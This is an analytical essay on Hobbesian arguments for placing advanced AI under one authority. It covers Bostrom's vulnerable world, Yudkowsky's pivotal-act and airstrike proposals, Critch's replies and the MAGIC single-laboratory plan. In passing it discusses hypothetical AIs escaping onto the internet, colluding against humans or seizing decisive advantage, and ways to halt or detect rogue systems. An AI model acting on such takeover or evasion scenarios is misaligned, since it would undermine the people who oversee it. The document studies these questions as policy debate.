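# Hobbesian arguments for concentrating control of advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

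## Hobbes's argument and the premises it needs when applied to AI

Hobbesian arguments about artificial intelligence hold that advanced AI is too dangerous to leave in many hands, so one authority should control or forbid it. Researchers, company executives and campaigners made such arguments between 2023 and 2026, but they disagreed about who the authority should be. Their proposals included a single international laboratory, a project led by the United States government, a coalition of democracies, a treaty body that would enforce a worldwide halt, and the state, as the only legitimate holder of force within its borders.

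In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals living without a government cannot be safe until one authority holds enough force to restrain them all. Hobbesian arguments about AI apply the same reasoning to rivals with dangerous power. Few of the people who have made these arguments would call themselves Hobbesians.

Five technical terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. Many of the arguments assume that AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI systems that do the work of AI researchers would build better systems, which would do that work better still. Writers call this very fast progress an intelligence explosion. A developer who came out of one ahead might hold a decisive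 strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so a thief who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

### From equality to the sovereign

Hobbes began, in chapter 13, with the claim that people are equally vulnerable to one another. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but nobody is strong enough to be safe, since the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. This equality leads to conflict because people of similar ability have similar hopes. When two of them want something that they cannot both have, neither has a reason to give way.

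Hobbes named three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people fight for gain, "diffidence" (an old word for distrust) makes them fight for safety, and glory makes them fight for reputation. Diffidence matters most to the argument, and it affects even people who mean no harm. Someone who has planted a field or built a house knows that others may come together to take it. Waiting for them is risky, so the most reasonable protection is what Hobbes called anticipation: mastering as many other people as possible, by force or trickery, until no one else is powerful enough to be a danger. Some people also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Their neighbours might have been content with little, but they cannot hold out for long on defence alone, so even a few aggressors can lead a whole population to arm and expand.

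Hobbes called the resulting condition war even when nobody was fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. As long as people know that others are willing to fight, and have no assurance of peace, they will not farm, build, trade or study, because they cannot count on keeping what they make. To readers who found this too gloomy, Hobbes pointed out that they locked their doors and chests even in a country with laws and armed officers.

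Scholars disagree about what goes wrong in Hobbes's state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists three readings. People may be short-sighted. They may be rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by refusing to cooperate but all end up worse off. Or the passions of some people, perhaps only a few, may overrule their judgement. The choice matters when the rivals are AI developers because the remedies differ. Better information may cure short-sightedness, and police can deal with a reckless few, but neither helps when rational developers each gain by refusing to cooperate.

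Hobbes thought that reason tells the parties to seek peace, and to give up their right to do whatever they like provided that others do the same. But an agreement alone is not enough, because the party that goes first cannot be sure the other will follow. Chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, considers a covenant in which each side promises to perform later and trusts the other. If no power stands over them both, any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant, because the party that performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". If such a power exists, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the first party must perform. Hobbes added a qualification that modern users of the argument tend to leave out. The suspicion must rest on something new, such as a later sign that the other side will not perform, and not on a danger both sides knew about when they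 signed. He also thought that some people are too proud to break promises, but that there are too few of them to rely on, and that fear is the passion to reckon with.

In chapter 17 Hobbes rejected three less demanding alternatives to a sovereign. A small alliance gives no security, because a small addition to the other side can tip the balance. A large crowd gives none if its members all follow their own judgement. Uniting for a single war gives none either, because the allies fall out once the common enemy has gone. He concluded that everyone must agree with everyone else to hand their power to one person or one assembly, and to authorise whatever that sovereign does for their peace and defence. He also counted it as real sovereignty when a conqueror spares the defeated on condition that they obey.

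In Hobbes's account, subjects make their covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, who has therefore promised nothing and cannot be in breach. The sovereign's powers must also stay together, because courts are useless without an army to enforce their rulings, and an army is useless without the power to raise money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument against limiting the sovereign as a regress. If another body decides whether the sovereign has overstepped, that body either has limits too and needs a further judge, or has none and is the true sovereign. Subjects do, however, keep the right to defend their own lives, and their duty to obey ends when the sovereign no longer protects them.

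Hobbes knew the objection that people under unlimited power may live miserably. He answered in chapter 18 that the worst any government does to its people in general is slight compared with the calamities of civil war. He added that rulers draw their own strength from the vigour of their subjects, so they gain nothing by weakening them.

John Locke replied in the *Second Treatise of Government* that an absolute ruler keeps all the liberty of the state of nature, with much more power and no fear of punishment. He compared people who accept such a ruler for safety to people who avoid polecats and foxes but are content "to be devoured by lions".

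### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* for a national government, not a global one. He saw that kings have no common power above them and face one another like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies along every frontier. But he thought this much less ruinous than a war between individuals, because each king protects his subjects' work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) adds that he considered leagues between states lawful and useful for as long as they last. Anyone who applies his argument to AI laboratories in rival countries has to explain why his distinction between individuals and states no longer holds.

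Nuclear weapons led some thinkers to support world government. Albert Einstein called in 1946 for one with sole control of offensive weapons. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the American realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that the nuclear revolution had made a world state logically necessary. The political scientists Daniel Deudney and Alexander Wendt later argued in Hobbes's terms that a state that an enemy can destroy in an afternoon is as vulnerable as a person in the state of nature. This vulnerability gives states the same equality that Hobbes's argument in chapter 13 assumes between people.

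No world state followed, which is a reason to doubt that a logical need for an authority will produce one. Neither superpower would submit to a common government, and the Soviet leadership saw Western plans for one as attempts to impose American capitalism. Deudney has since given up on the world state as impractical and now argues for arrangements of mutual restraint.

Two eighteenth-century objections also apply to AI with little change. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre extended Hobbes's reasoning to the princes of Europe and proposed a permanent federation with power to punish members that broke its rules. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but he argued that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. Immanuel Kant objected to the result itself. He argued that a single power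 over all nations would become a "soulless despotism", and that it would collapse into anarchy anyway because laws weaken as the territory under them grows.

### The five premises

Put in terms of AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Threat: advanced AI lets one actor do catastrophic or decisive harm.
2. Rivalry: several developers will race, or one of them will fail.
3. Unenforceable promises: agreements without an enforcer will not hold.
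4. Feasible control: one authority can take control in time, and keep it, without causing the conflict that it exists to prevent.
5. Lesser evil: this authority is less dangerous than the rivalry.

Therefore one authority should hold enough force over AI to restrain every developer.

The Hobbesian case for central control fails if any one of the five premises is false, though somebody might still favour central control on other grounds. If AI cannot do harm on that scale, competition between developers is like competition in any other industry, and ordinary law can deal with it. If it can, but developers are careful and content to wait, nobody needs restraining. If they race, but can watch one another closely enough to enforce an agreement, a treaty will do, as Hobbes himself allowed for leagues of states. If agreements fail too, but no authority can get control in time, or can get it only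 by starting a war, the attempt adds a danger and removes none, which is Rousseau's complaint. And if the authority would be worse than the race, as Locke and Kant feared, people should prefer the race.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would be only about one-third confident in all five, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. In fact the premises are linked, and accepting one can make another more or less plausible. A larger threat makes it easier to accept a powerful authority as the lesser evil. But if the threat is large because an intelligence explosion is close, there is less time to set up the authority, so feasible control becomes less plausible. An advocate can fairly reply that governments act on much less than certainty when the stakes are high. This justifies acting on an uncertain threat, but it is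 a weaker defence of the feasible control and lesser evil premises, because being wrong about those could itself lead to war or tyranny.

The threat premise comes in two forms. In the first, many actors could each cause a catastrophe, for instance because stolen model weights have spread a dangerous capability around the world. This is close to Hobbes's state of nature, because everybody is vulnerable to everybody. In the second, a single developer gains a decisive strategic advantage, and Hobbes's assumption of equality no longer holds. In the state of nature, anticipation never ends because nobody can get strong enough to stop worrying about the others. A developer with a decisive lead could get that strong, so the pressure to race is greater than anything in *Leviathan*. But an authority that would protect everyone from a dominant actor would have to be a dominant actor itself, so the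 more seriously one takes this form of the threat, the more one has to explain why that authority would be the lesser evil.

The premise about rivalry also has two forms. Developers may cut corners because they fear losing, which is the prisoner's dilemma reading of Hobbes. Even without a race, there may be too many developers, since the chance that at least one makes a fatal mistake rises with their number. Later authors tried to calculate this risk. Hobbes also didn't have to consider a weapon that might act against its owner. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a sole authority that builds one can fail just as a company can. An authority that only forbids building one avoids this problem, but it has to stop everyone else for as long as the danger lasts.

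*Leviathan* is least helpful on the premise that control is feasible. The parties have to make the covenant that creates the sovereign before any sovereign exists to enforce it, and the other route to sovereignty is conquest. Some AI writers have looked for a shortcut in a "pivotal act", a single action, usually carried out with powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI.

The lesser evil premise is probably weaker for AI than it was for Hobbes. He reassured readers that a ruler needs vigorous subjects to fight wars and pay taxes. A government whose AI systems did most of the work and much of the fighting would need its subjects less, and would lose less by mistreating them. However, Hobbes was comparing government with civil war, which people survive and recover from, while some of the AI arguments compare it with human extinction, which is worse than almost any government.

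### Bostrom's urn

The closest precursor to these arguments is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technology in general. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought that humanity had avoided black balls by luck rather than care, and that it had never learned to un-invent a technology.

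An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In his main illustration, he imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close the physics departments and confiscate the glass, but the method would leak, or somebody abroad would rediscover it. Among millions of people, some hundreds would be willing to destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, in a delusion, or to see what would happen. In 1933, nobody knew that nuclear weapons would turn out to be harder to make than this.

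Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where national security is at stake. Human motives also vary widely, so that many actors follow their own interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts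 over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he thought lesser disasters could also outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

Bostrom's argument goes further than Hobbes's in one respect. International relations scholars use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government over states. Bostrom pointed out that anarchy also exists within states, because even well-run ones fail to prevent every murder, and that this failure would matter far more if every murderer had a bomb.

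Besides the battery-and-glass bomb, which makes destruction too easy, Bostrom described a case where a few powerful actors face strong incentives to destroy. During the Cold War, both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, so neither gained much by attacking first. If those forces had been easy to find and destroy, mutual fear could have led to all-out war between governments that did not want one. Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might create such a situation, and in a note to the paper he described the race to superintelligence almost as later writers would. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

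Bostrom rejected a general halt to technological development as unrealistic and itself catastrophic, though he favoured slowing particularly dangerous lines of work. Changing people's motives would do little if one determined person could cause a catastrophe. That left preventive policing and global governance. To show what the policing might require, he imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software screens the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would mean a body that could compel states to comply. Bostrom noted that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

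Bostrom doubted that creating such powers could wait until the danger was plain. Decades of effort brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though nuclear war was widely recognized as a real threat. A surveillance system also takes years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

Bostrom's paper makes a conditional case for three of the five premises, namely threat, rivalry and unenforceable promises, and leaves the other two open. He wrote that he would say little about the difficulties of policing and world governance and almost nothing about their downsides. He did name some downsides, including despots made safe from rebellion and a world order with a "single point of failure", but he did not judge the overall balance. He did not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident that it is false. The paper therefore gives one reason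 for central control, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. After 2023, people who proposed central control of AI had to go further. They needed to show that a particular technology was a black ball, and most of them also had a particular authority in mind.

### Naming Hobbes, or only reasoning like him

Some texts on AI use Hobbes's name or vocabulary, though not always for his purpose. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) compares a world of many AI agents pursuing their own goals to the state of nature, and proposes an "AI Leviathan" in which a multitude of agents hand over power in return for protection and order. The subjects are AI systems rather than companies or states, and the sovereign is the group of agents. The paper acknowledges that the agents might collude against humans, and that the arrangement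 would be useless if one agent were stronger than all the rest combined. It therefore needs the rough equality of power that Hobbes assumed among people. Other writers who use Hobbes's terms ask whether AI will leave the state too weak or too strong. Some of them hope to stay in what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor, where state and society are both strong enough to keep liberty alive.

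A second group speaks of a monopoly on force. The phrase comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined a state as the body that successfully claims the only legitimate use of force in its territory. Wendt's prediction of a world state uses the same language. Although the phrase sounds like Hobbes, Weber used it to define the state, whereas Hobbes gave a reason to want one. A warning that a company with superintelligence could break the state's monopoly describes a shift of power. Concluding that the state should take control of the company also requires the premise that the state is the lesser evil.

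The largest group shares only the structure of Hobbes's argument. Bostrom does not appeal to Hobbes in his case for policing and governance, and neither do many of the people who propose a single laboratory, a leading coalition or an enforced halt. These planners mostly want an authority limited by votes, inspections or a treaty. Hobbes would have said that whoever enforces those limits is the real sovereign. The planners never accepted Hobbes's absolutism, so their critics have to attack one of the five premises instead.

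## Pivotal acts and the call for a shutdown by force, 2022–2023

The idea that one laboratory should use advanced AI to stop all the others comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He set it out in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. Less than a year later, in an essay for Time magazine, he proposed that an alliance of states stop AI developers instead. He did not cite Hobbes in either text, but both arguments share the structure of Hobbes's, because in both, nobody is safe until someone can restrain every developer on Earth.

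### Why one careful laboratory would not be enough

Yudkowsky thought that alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, was so difficult that the first dangerously powerful AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. Even if one group built a safe one, he argued, the world would still be in danger, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. By his rough account, two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five other actors could too. After that, ever weaker actors could do it with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. His usual example of a careless competitor was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

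Yudkowsky considered two easier alternatives. The powerful developers could all hold back together, but this would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Or the careful group could build only a weak, harmless AI. He compared this to building a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that the first group or groups to have AGI must use it for a pivotal act that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned one.

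Yudkowsky's standard example was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train AI. An AGI would design nanomachines to find and destroy the chips. He meant this as a mild overestimate of the power that any sufficient act would require, not as a plan. Nanomachines that have to work in the open, all over the world, would be needlessly hard to align, and he assumed that an easier act existed. He thought that every pivotal act he knew of was far outside acceptable politics, so he used the example to discuss that amount of power without advocating a particular use of it.

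He also used the example to test alignment proposals, asking how a method could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals failed, he wrote, because the resulting AI would be either too weak for the task or so strong that the method no longer made it easy to align.

Yudkowsky argued that there was no "weak" pivotal act, meaning one that a harmless AI could carry out, though people often hoped for one. Rival developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If those people could stop them without help, they could do it now. So they need an AI that can work out things they cannot, and such an AI is too capable for weakness alone to make it safe. He compared it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers have built in the properties that prevent this.

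This argument rests on a strong version of the rivalry premise, which requires only that the number of capable developers keeps growing, even if none of them feels pressure to race. It also changes the premise about unenforceable promises. Hobbes worried that the parties to an agreement would break it, whereas Yudkowsky argued that an agreement can fail even if every party keeps it, because newcomers who never joined it will eventually be able to build the same technology.

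The leading group must also be far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a sharp gain in capability that might provide such a lead. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) objected that this gain had not yet come, even though developers were already using AI heavily in their own research. If progress stays gradual, a lone laboratory is less likely to be able to carry out a pivotal act. But others would still catch up, so the danger the act was supposed to remove would remain.

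### A government over computing

Burning the existing chips would not be enough, since factories would make more. Yudkowsky accepted this, and counted the act as pivotal only if the nanomachines also prevented anyone from building new clusters of networked GPUs. Whoever performs a pivotal act therefore has to decide indefinitely which computers people may own, and enforce that decision in every country. One sceptical commenter concluded that the AI team would have to become a world government.

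Hobbes held that a sovereign gains power by agreement or by conquest. A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act would have no agreement behind it, so it could rule only by conquest. Yudkowsky defended such an act on the grounds that the alternative was extinction. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. If the alternative is extinction, almost any ruler is the lesser evil, and the argument gives no reason to trust the laboratory beyond its success at alignment.

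Feasible control is the weakest premise here, and Yudkowsky doubted it himself. The laboratory would have to solve alignment at its first serious attempt, which he did not expect anyone to do, and then use the result without being stopped. A reader asked him whether the nearest government would not simply arrest the team and confiscate its AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he did not see how a laboratory could realistically get into the required position, even if it had solved alignment. The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The reader replied that larger governments would be very tempted to seize the AGI from a small country that had just destroyed a lot of other people's property.

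An engineer made the more practical objection that even if an AI designs a clever nanomachine, somebody has to build the factory, wait months for components, find out why the first version does not work and try again. Competitors and governments would notice. The computer worm Stuxnet, which probably took two governments to create, attacked one known type of equipment at Iranian nuclear sites and destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges, while a pivotal act has to reach nearly everything. Yudkowsky's supporters would answer that a superintelligence could find a much shorter route, for instance through self-replicating machines modelled on living cells. Nobody can rule that out, but a plan to secure the world should not depend on it.

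### Critch's objections to the intention

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticized pivotal acts two months before Yudkowsky published his list. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he reported that dozens of people had told him that the first group with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. Some were joking, but at least a dozen were not. By force he meant methods that violate private property or the norms of public communication, or threaten to. His examples included hacking into competitors' systems, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, and flooding the media with campaigns against them.

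Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue after one group built the first safe AGI, another would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first group therefore had to stop the others itself.

Most of his case concerns the years before any act takes place. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As the team grows, its members will know one another less well and start to suspect that some colleagues might turn against the plan. If they ever get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence, and people under that pressure act rashly.

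The plan would also leak, since employees change jobs. Other laboratories would learn that a competitor was willing to destroy their equipment, and their staff might fear being hurt if the attack went wrong. Critch expected these laboratories to race harder and take more risks in response.

This is Hobbes's anticipation applied to laboratories. A laboratory planning a pivotal act lacks a sovereign's power to keep the peace until it succeeds, and until then it is only the most frightening of the rivals. The plan makes the rivalry worse until it is finished, and an advocate has to count that harm even if the plan never works. Critch's prediction is hard to test because he found no successful laboratory that endorsed pivotal acts. He wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to.

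Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, extended the objection from laboratories to states in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that a laboratory with enough hard power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond and how difficult it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

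### Who else could do it

Critch thought that humanity should develop the means to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI had escaped onto the internet or a country was building one irresponsibly. A non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics, would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he objected to AGI developers planning to build and use such weapons. He expected companies to develop surprising capabilities before they reached AGI, and he wanted them to demonstrate these to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

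In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), published shortly after Yudkowsky's list, Critch imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment apparently running rogue AI. He would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part and installed it in their own jurisdictions. He claimed only that attempting the pivotal process would be safer, since the change would come piece by piece and no single institution would alarm all the others. He did not predict that the states and companies would manage to coordinate.

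Yudkowsky replied that Critch had made the same coercion sound milder by leaving it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank that these things are scary. He thought the idea of emergency weapons was obviously impossible in real life, and he invited Critch to start with something easier, such as a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

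The question about countries that refuse is a good one, and Critch's sketch does not answer it. If the emitters work only where governments have agreed to them, a rogue developer can move elsewhere, and making them work everywhere means using force against states that did not consent. But Yudkowsky also asked whether the people in control would stay friendly to the citizens under them, and a private laboratory would find that question at least as hard to answer.

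Other readers thought Critch had misdiagnosed his opponents. One wrote that they disagreed with him because they were more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, not because they were committing a fallacy. Telling such people that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. Defenders of pivotal acts added that if there is even a ten per cent chance humanity will need one, making the subject disreputable leaves everyone less prepared. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act was necessary were already unwilling to discuss it openly.

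So the dispute depends largely on how likely ordinary politics is to work. Christiano shared much of the pessimism about it, writing that a decision not to build powerful AI requires the kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were plain. But he noted that Yudkowsky gave humanity almost no chance of surviving by the technical route, and he thought a policy success, though historically unusual, was more likely than that. He also saw no need for a single decisive act, because aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the resources an unaligned system would need to grow explosively.

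### The Time essay

By March 2023 Yudkowsky was arguing for the political route himself. An open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He replied in Time on 29 March, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), that six months was far too short because making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over time as algorithms became more efficient. This would offset progress in software without stopping it, so the proposal did not meet the condition he had set in 2022, when he wrote that restraint would only delay disaster unless hardware and software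 progress both came to a severe halt. He was tempted to exempt AIs trained only on problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

Two passages caused most of the controversy. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

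The essay came up at a White House press briefing. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they did not stop their research. He denied this. He wanted the allies to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He explained that he had mentioned the air strike because laws and treaties rest on force, and a writer who proposes one should be honest about what enforcing it could involve. He also argued for being explicit because wars have started when one side did not understand what would make the other fight. He made both points again in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), using the language of a state monopoly on violence.

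### Would the strike be worth the risk?

Some critics thought the proposal would discredit everyone who worried about AI. There was little evidence either way. One reader sent the essay to four friends outside the field. One friend was persuaded that a drastic slowdown made sense, and another found the danger plausible but the writing overwrought.

The legal objection is stronger. Treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and critics knew of none that authorised an attack on a non-signatory that had not attacked first. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, and one of his defenders added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Neither led to a full-scale war. But no treaty had authorised the Osirak raid. In both cases, a nuclear power also attacked a country without nuclear weapons,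 so the strikes are weak evidence of what would happen if someone bombed a data centre in China.

One commenter on the Time essay argued that the policy made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20 per cent. That is too quick. Let $d$ be the chance that the data centre causes extinction if nobody stops it, $q$ the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and $f$ the badness of that war as a fraction of the badness of extinction. If the strike is certain to remove the danger, the expected harm falls when

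$$d > qf.$$

With $d = 0.99$, the strike is justified at almost any risk of war. With $d = 0.2$, and a war half as bad as extinction, it is justified only if the risk of war is below 40 per cent. A strike on a weak country could pass that test, but one on a major nuclear power might well fail. The real threshold is lower, because the target state might rebuild in secret and because one building accounts for only part of the 20 per cent risk from all AI development. Someone with moderate fears could therefore support enforcing the moratorium against small states but not large ones, but then it would not bind the countries most able to break it.

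### An alliance that has to agree first

The Time proposal improves on the pivotal act because a group of governments has a better claim to use force than a private laboratory does, and because it can forbid superintelligence without building it. Both differences make the lesser evil premise easier to accept. Critics of the pivotal act had asked how a laboratory could escape government control. The difficulty for the moratorium is getting governments to form the alliance and act, and Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect them to.

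Once the leading powers had joined, they could probably coerce a small outsider, perhaps without bombing anything, since diplomacy and sanctions would come first. But they would have no common power above themselves. If the United States or China decided to resume training, the others could stop it only by risking the kind of war the alliance is supposed to make unnecessary. Among its strongest members, the moratorium would be what Hobbes called a league, which lasts as long as the members find it useful.

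Yudkowsky answered that they would keep finding it useful if they understood the danger. He wanted the United States to show China that it was not seeking an advantage, because superintelligence "can have no true owner" and would kill everyone, including the people who built it. If every government believed this, none would have a reason to cheat, and the rivalry would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Force would be necessary only against the few who did not believe it. But a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would want one and would expect its rivals to want one too. The proposal therefore depends on the major powers sharing a belief about alignment before any authority exists that could make them act on it.

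In 2023 MIRI set out to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its staff later drafted one, published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

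## One international laboratory with a legal monopoly, 2023–2024

Two weeks after Yudkowsky's essay in Time, the Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), which proposed that governments ban all attempts to build AGI outside a single laboratory. Hogarth, who had invested in more than fifty AI start-ups, called his proposal "the Island". Researchers would work on AGI in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and nothing they made could be sold outside it until they had proved it safe. His precedent was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which governments had run jointly for almost seventy years without a profit motive. Within months the British government made Hogarth chair of its AI taskforce.

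The Island was a thought experiment in a newspaper essay. In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, turned much the same idea into a design for an institution. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The paper shares only the structure of Hobbes's argument. It does not mention him, and the monopoly it proposes is on research rather than force.

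### Four features

The first feature is exclusivity. Leading AI experts would work in a single facility, and training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power would be illegal elsewhere. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

MAGIC would also put safety ahead of capability. It would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. It would slowly move on to stronger systems only after building provably safe ones that matched existing capabilities. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

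Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme, with isolated hardware, biometric locks, background checks and separate teams that know little about one another's work. Scientists who leaked secrets could go to prison, and those who left could not take similar jobs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral site such as Singapore, which Yudkowsky had also named for his emergency pact. They cited the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

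Finally, any country could join MAGIC, though the United States and China might lead it. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. A state with no chance of winning the AI race would also gain some influence over AI by joining.

### From oversight to monopoly

Many proposals in 2023 relied on auditors who would test a model after a company had trained it. Hausenloy and colleagues' central argument was that an AI might improve rapidly during training, so a test at the end could come too late. They argued that somebody therefore had to watch the training itself and be able to abort it, which they took to require central, constant oversight. They concluded that governments should move all advanced AI development into one facility and forbid it elsewhere.

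The step from constant oversight to a single facility is weak, because governments could instead put inspectors in several laboratories and let them stop any run that looked dangerous. An earlier proposal for compute thresholds, which the paper drew on, worked this way. Developers could exceed even its higher threshold if they made a good enough case for safety. A plan reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) also keeps several companies in several countries, all scaling up slowly under a verified agreement between the major powers.

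The argument for a monopoly, rather than just oversight, depends on the premises about rivalry and unenforceable promises. The paper partly supports the premise about rivalry by arguing that safe designs carry a "safety tax". They are slower to build and less capable, so a competitive market favours unsafe ones. A sole developer can accept these disadvantages because it has no competitors.

Miotti argued for the other premise in *Taking control* (2023), a companion report for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. He attacked "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards as the models improve. His most Hobbesian complaint was that a company could abandon its policy if it decided a competitor was creating unacceptable risk, and each company would judge for itself when that had happened. Hobbes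 had made the same complaint about covenants without a common power to enforce them.

This is a good argument against voluntary promises, but a regulator with power over all the companies would also solve the problem it raises. *Taking control* proposes such a regulator for part of the industry. Companies could train intermediate-sized models if they first gave the regulator evidence of safety, and MAGIC's monopoly would begin only above a higher threshold. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, raising the alarm and quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model. Governments would practise using it, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

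### Enforcing the ban by counting operations

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested barring everyone outside the laboratory from training a model with more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). They chose to limit this total, called training compute, rather than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. One expert they cited thought that perhaps thirty organisations could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model.

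Enforcement would start with the cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers. Member states would order them to block any training run above the limit and would check one another's compliance. According to the paper, this should need no new monitoring within each country, since cloud companies already track what their customers use. That seems optimistic, because Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so developers would often be responsible for reporting runs they want to carry out themselves.

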